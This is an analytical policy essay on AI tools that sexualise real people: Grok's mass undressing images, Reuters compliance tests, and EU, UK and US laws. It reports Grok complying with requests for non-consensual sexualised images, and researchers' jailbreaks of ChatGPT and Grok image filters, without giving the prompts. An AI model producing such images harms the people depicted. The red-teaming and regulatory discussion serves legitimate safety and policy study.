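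Chinese regulations are stricter about AI services that companies host within the country, especially on political content. For open models, a national standards body, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities disclose risks and define prohibited uses more clearly. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. Webster doubts that dissidents with private models would threaten Communist Party rule enough to prompt a clampdown, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet so closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason. If someone used an altered Chinese model to carry out a serious attack on China, the government could stop the next release, but it would have no more power than anyone else to recall the model used in the attack.

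## Image generators and sexual images of real people

Governments have mostly left developers free to publish open models and to sell chatbots whose safeguards can be bypassed. In 2026, however, the European Union and Britain both outlawed "nudification" tools, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Pressure for the EU's ban followed a scandal on the social network X, where Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner xAI (now SpaceXAI), produced images of real people undressed when users asked for them.

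### The Grok images

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, The Independent reported. Users could send a request to Grok's account, which publicly posted the altered picture. Interest surged on December 31, after xAI's founder, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

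Two independent estimates put the number of sexualised images in the millions. The Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated conservatively that 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and counted men and children too. It classed 65 percent as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million.

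The center found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the count is small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the center classified every image correctly.

Both counts used a broad definition. The center included people in underwear or swimwear, and neither count established how many of the pictures showed real people who had not consented. The number of non-consensual images was therefore probably lower than three million, though the many complaints from victims leave little doubt that it was very large.

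Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on January 15, at least a week after Grok made them. Anyone with an image's direct URL could still open it even after X removed the post.

### The restrictions and how well they held

X first limited image creation to paying users, on January 8 or 9, which greatly reduced the number of images. On January 14 it added technical restrictions and said nobody could get Grok's public account to produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" anymore. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored such requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

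The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. Nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person had not consented. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, carried by the Irish Examiner, reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade the person. Two weeks later Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts. The fall from 82 to 67 percent might reflect a change to the system, but with so few attempts it could also be chance.

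ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests. This comparison is more damaging to xAI than the rate at which Grok complied, because it shows that ordinary safeguards could have stopped these requests. The reporters used no jailbreak and stated openly what they wanted and why it was wrong, so Grok's result reflects a missing safeguard rather than a weak one.

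In another test, a reporter for The Verge got Grok to undress photos of himself for free, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Grok's website did not require an account, so people could easily avoid the paid-only rule on X by going there.

### Investigations and temporary blocks

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and some countries, including Malaysia, banned Grok. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident register, says some governments lifted their bans after xAI introduced safety measures. The entry is dated January 23. In the second round of Reuters tests a few days later, Grok still complied two-thirds of the time, so at least some governments seem to have accepted measures that covered the public account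 better than the chatbot itself. A temporary ban can get a company to act quickly, but an authority that lifts the ban without testing the product loses most of its leverage.

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a case against X under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* mentions possible fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue. But Ofcom could not investigate xAI, which made the images. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that the Act limited Ofcom's power over images that a standalone chatbot creates, so Ofcom examined whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on the network. The procedure is also deliberately slow. If Ofcom thinks a company has failed in its duties, it issues a provisional decision with its evidence, and the company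 can respond before the final decision.

On January 26, the European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to manage the risks they create. More than ten months later, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still called it a "critical stress test" and asked whether Europe needed new AI rules or only needed to enforce its existing ones.

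The British experience suggests that a law about platforms can deal with Grok posting an image in public, but may not cover the same chatbot making the same image in a private session. Better enforcement would have helped in January, but it would not have closed that gap.

### Filters that failed under light pressure

The rivals that refused the Reuters requests were still vulnerable to less direct ones. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that Mindgard, a British AI security company, found a way past OpenAI's safeguards on January 1, 2026. The bypass worked for images of both real and invented people, and could put them in sexualised positions. Mindgard told OpenAI on January 28 and published its notice on February 19.

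In June the BBC reported further work by Mindgard, this time on GPT-5.4. After the researchers slightly changed a widely known prompt, ChatGPT produced sexualised and violent images that the prompt had not explicitly requested. OpenAI said it had investigated and added protections against such prompts. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that the researchers then found other ways round the new protections. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* reports that they could also still get nude deepfakes of real people, despite OpenAI's claims.

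A month later, Mindgard used the same prompt to get pictures of nude women from Grok, a competitor's product, with little or no further instruction, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

In October, researchers reported a technique that got recent OpenAI and Google models to produce nude images. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article, says the technique worked with "relative consistency" and that neither company had yet explained how it would respond.

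None of these accounts includes a success rate for the bypasses. They also concern different harms. A nude picture of an invented adult breaks the companies' rules but, unlike one of a classmate, has no real person as its victim. Mindgard's February notice and part of its June work involved real people, but it is unclear from the accounts of the Grok jailbreak and the October technique whether those did.

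### The EU bans a purpose and a lack of safeguards

The AI Act's general duties require developers of high-risk systems to plan for foreseeable misuse. The much stricter Article 5 lists practices that the Act forbids. The 2026 amendments added two practices to that list. One concerns systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material.

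The ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026. Parliament made the ban a condition of any deal. It has applied since December 2. *Chapter II*, a guide to the Act's prohibitions, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

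The ban applies to developers and sellers in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make such material. The second is when the system's design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome and correct observed or reported misuse.

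The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* incompletely described the ban as covering tools whose "primary purpose" is to undress people. This leaves out the second situation, and such a ban would not have covered Grok. The guide to the prohibitions overstates the ban when it says that Article 5 applies whatever safeguards a company uses, because the legality of a general image tool depends on its safeguards. The amendment's preamble also states that developers may still build the technical ability to generate such images, so the ban does not cover a capability by itself.

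AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, had requested something close to this. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that no company can guarantee that its safeguards will hold, so lawmakers should not ban systems whose safeguards people can bypass "only with considerable effort". The final text draws the line at technical modification instead. The difference could matter for a jailbreak that takes an expert 200 hours of writing prompts, which requires considerable effort but changes nothing in the system. A developer would have to argue that such a jailbreak was not reasonably foreseeable, which gets harder once somebody posts it.

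The ban is also limited to depictions of exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, and of sexually explicit activity. The preamble expressly excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are not showing. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, and the Reuters reporters never requested nudity, so most of the 45 images they got in the first test would probably fall outside the ban. Lawmakers had a reason for this limit, since a wider ban could cover a shop's tool for trying on swimwear. But a company could comply fully and still let users humiliate people with the kind of images that caused the outcry.

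### Britain's offence and its defence

Since June 29, Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a criminal offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply "a thing" for use as a "generator of purported intimate images". A thing can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and a company's directors can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or connived at it.

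To establish the purpose required for the offence, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was for that use. They do not have to prove what the maker privately intended. An app called a photo editor but advertised with before-and-after pictures of undressed women would presumably meet this test, whatever its terms of service said.

An accused maker can cite its safeguards as a defence, but it must prove that it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool from creating such images without consent. That wording sounds more demanding than the EU's "reasonable and adequate" measures. The maker of a general image tool may never need the defence, because a reasonable person would probably not think that OpenAI, for example, supplies ChatGPT for making intimate images. That would be harder to argue for a product with a prominent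 feature for altering photos of people, no working filter, and a record of mass misuse.

Merely possessing such a tool is not an offence under the Act, though a parallel offence for *Child sexual abuse image-generators* does cover possession. However, Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent* explains that creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime in itself since February 6, 2026.

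The British law also requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The government plans to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content, which would close the gap that kept xAI out of the January investigation. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

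### American law and removal after publication

The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025, applies to images rather than the tools that generate them. It criminalizes publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-made image that looks authentic. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty.

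The Act does not require image generators to have filters. A law professor told Reuters that the FTC could act against xAI for unfair or deceptive practices, but that individual states were more likely to act.

Removal works better against a single leaked photograph than against a generator. Even if a platform deletes a reported picture and every identical copy, somebody can make a slightly different one in seconds, and the victim has to report that one too. Two days is also a long time for a picture to circulate in a school. But the duty to remove pictures applies no matter how someone made them, so it protects victims of tools that no regulator can reach.

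| Law | What it prohibits | Role of safeguards | Duty of a general image tool whose filter leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Systems made for the purpose, and systems that foreseeably produce such images without adequate safeguards | Decide whether a general tool is legal | Keep the filter adequate and correct reported bypasses |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Making or supplying a tool for that use, as a reasonable person would see it | A defence that the maker has to prove | Probably none under this offence, unless the tool appears to be for that use |
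| US Take It Down Act | Publishing the image | None | None for the generator, but platforms must remove the image on request |

### What counts as an adequate filter

The EU's preamble gives the fullest description of an adequate safeguard. It lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, including when people circumvent them in foreseeable ways. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" such images, which sounds stricter than reducing their likelihood, but neither text sets a numerical threshold.

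Grok as it was in January would fail on any reading if it had produced nudity as readily as it produced bikinis. Competitors refused the same requests, so its safeguards were plainly behind the state of the art. ChatGPT is a harder case. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* acknowledges that the tool's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing sexual deepfakes, so the company could hardly call that outcome unforeseeable. OpenAI has several layers of protection and responded to Mindgard's report, but the researchers got past the new protections too. They could still make nude deepfakes about five months after first finding that they could get sexualised images of real people.

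A regulator should probably treat one new bypass as a reason to require a repair, and a series of easy ones as evidence that the filter is inadequate. Otherwise a company could keep complying indefinitely by blocking each prompt after someone reported it. The speed of the repair also matters, as it did for Fable 5, though the law sets no deadline.

It is also unclear whether the regulator should judge a tool by its failure rate or by the number of images it lets through. Suppose a popular tool blocks 99.9 percent of two million attempts a day and lets through 2,000 images, while an obscure one blocks 80 percent of 500 attempts and lets through 100. The preamble refers to the likelihood "in each specific case", which suggests that the rate counts. The popular tool would then pass, although it lets through 20 times as many images.

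A company's policy on legal erotica affects how difficult filtering is. OpenAI prohibits nearly all erotic images, so its filter can block nudity without identifying the people in the picture. This provides a safety margin, because a small failure produces an image that breaks the rules but may have no victim. Grok's app let users make sexual content in private. A filter for such a product has to determine whether each person is real and has consented, which a picture alone rarely shows. The EU allows tools intended for intimate images if they can reliably collect and demonstrate consent. A dishonest user may claim to be the person in the photo, so the tool would need some way to check identity.

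Testers also need protection from these laws, because they can check a filter only by trying to make the generator produce illegal images. The EU's preamble says that legitimate red-teaming for child sexual abuse material can fall within an exception in national law.

### Tools that people run at home

The main objection to all of these bans is that people can download an image generator and use it without any filter. Image models are small compared with leading chatbots. FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weight model from October 2026, can edit pictures precisely and runs on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. People don't need Grok to undress someone in a photo, and prosecutors in London or Brussels will rarely find out about a file on a private computer.

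The wording of the EU's AI Act may leave two gaps in its ban on such systems. The Act's rules for "deployers" do not apply to personal, non-professional use, so the ban on using these systems may not cover a person at home, although national criminal law can. The ban may also not cover the developer of an open model if users have to retrain it first, since retraining could count as a significant technical modification. Retraining is cheap, and it is unclear whether "significant" refers to how much of the system changes or how much work the change takes.

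A person who retrains an open model to undress people and then publishes it is covered more clearly by British law and the EU ban than by the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. In Britain, that person has adapted and supplied a generator. In the EU, anyone who offers a finished system for this purpose breaks the ban, however little computing it took to make. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted this allocation of liability, which falls on those who remove the safeguards and not on the original developer.

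App stores and model libraries may matter more than individual makers, because they are easier to find. The British Act exempts an internet service that unknowingly stores such a generator for someone else, but only if the service removes it promptly after learning of it. A report from a victims' group could therefore force a store to choose between deleting an app and risking prosecution. There is little public evidence yet on how often stores remove these apps or how much the apps' traffic falls afterwards.

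The reply to the objection is that most people use whatever is easiest, and the Grok episode strongly supports this. Undressing tools had existed for years, and AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that people could easily find them on Telegram and Discord. Yet Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest deepfake forums, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. The comparison is rough, because videos take more work than pictures and the forum's material was more explicit, but convenience clearly made a large difference. The number of images fell as soon as X charged for the feature. Apparently not everyone switched to a free tool elsewhere, although nobody has counted how many moved to Grok's own app.

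How much a ban prevents depends on how many images each user makes. Suppose 100,000 people would make one image each with a button on a social network, and another 2,000 would make 50 each with whatever tool they could get. Removing the button would stop about 98 percent of the users but only half of the images. The remaining users may also include the worst, such as stalkers and abusive former partners.

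Even so, halving the number of images would be a large benefit. Unlike a biological attack, each misuse usually hurts one person or a few, so a safeguard that can sometimes be bypassed still prevents harm roughly in proportion to the images it stops. The EU's approach therefore suits intimate images better than a ban on every tool that could produce them, which would cover almost all image software and still not reach the copies of that software on people's computers.

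*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, also criticized EU lawmakers for rushing the prohibitions and bypassing the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing Article 5. This complaint has some merit because "adequate" is vague, and a slower process might have produced a test that companies could apply before release. But the delay would have left the easiest tools legal for longer, and the Commission can still publish guidance on what an adequate filter has to withstand.

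Enforcement may be simpler against Grok than against smaller products, because the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large platforms and does not have to show that an image spread on X. The prohibitions took effect only on December 2, so it is too early to tell how the Office will judge a filter that works most of the time.
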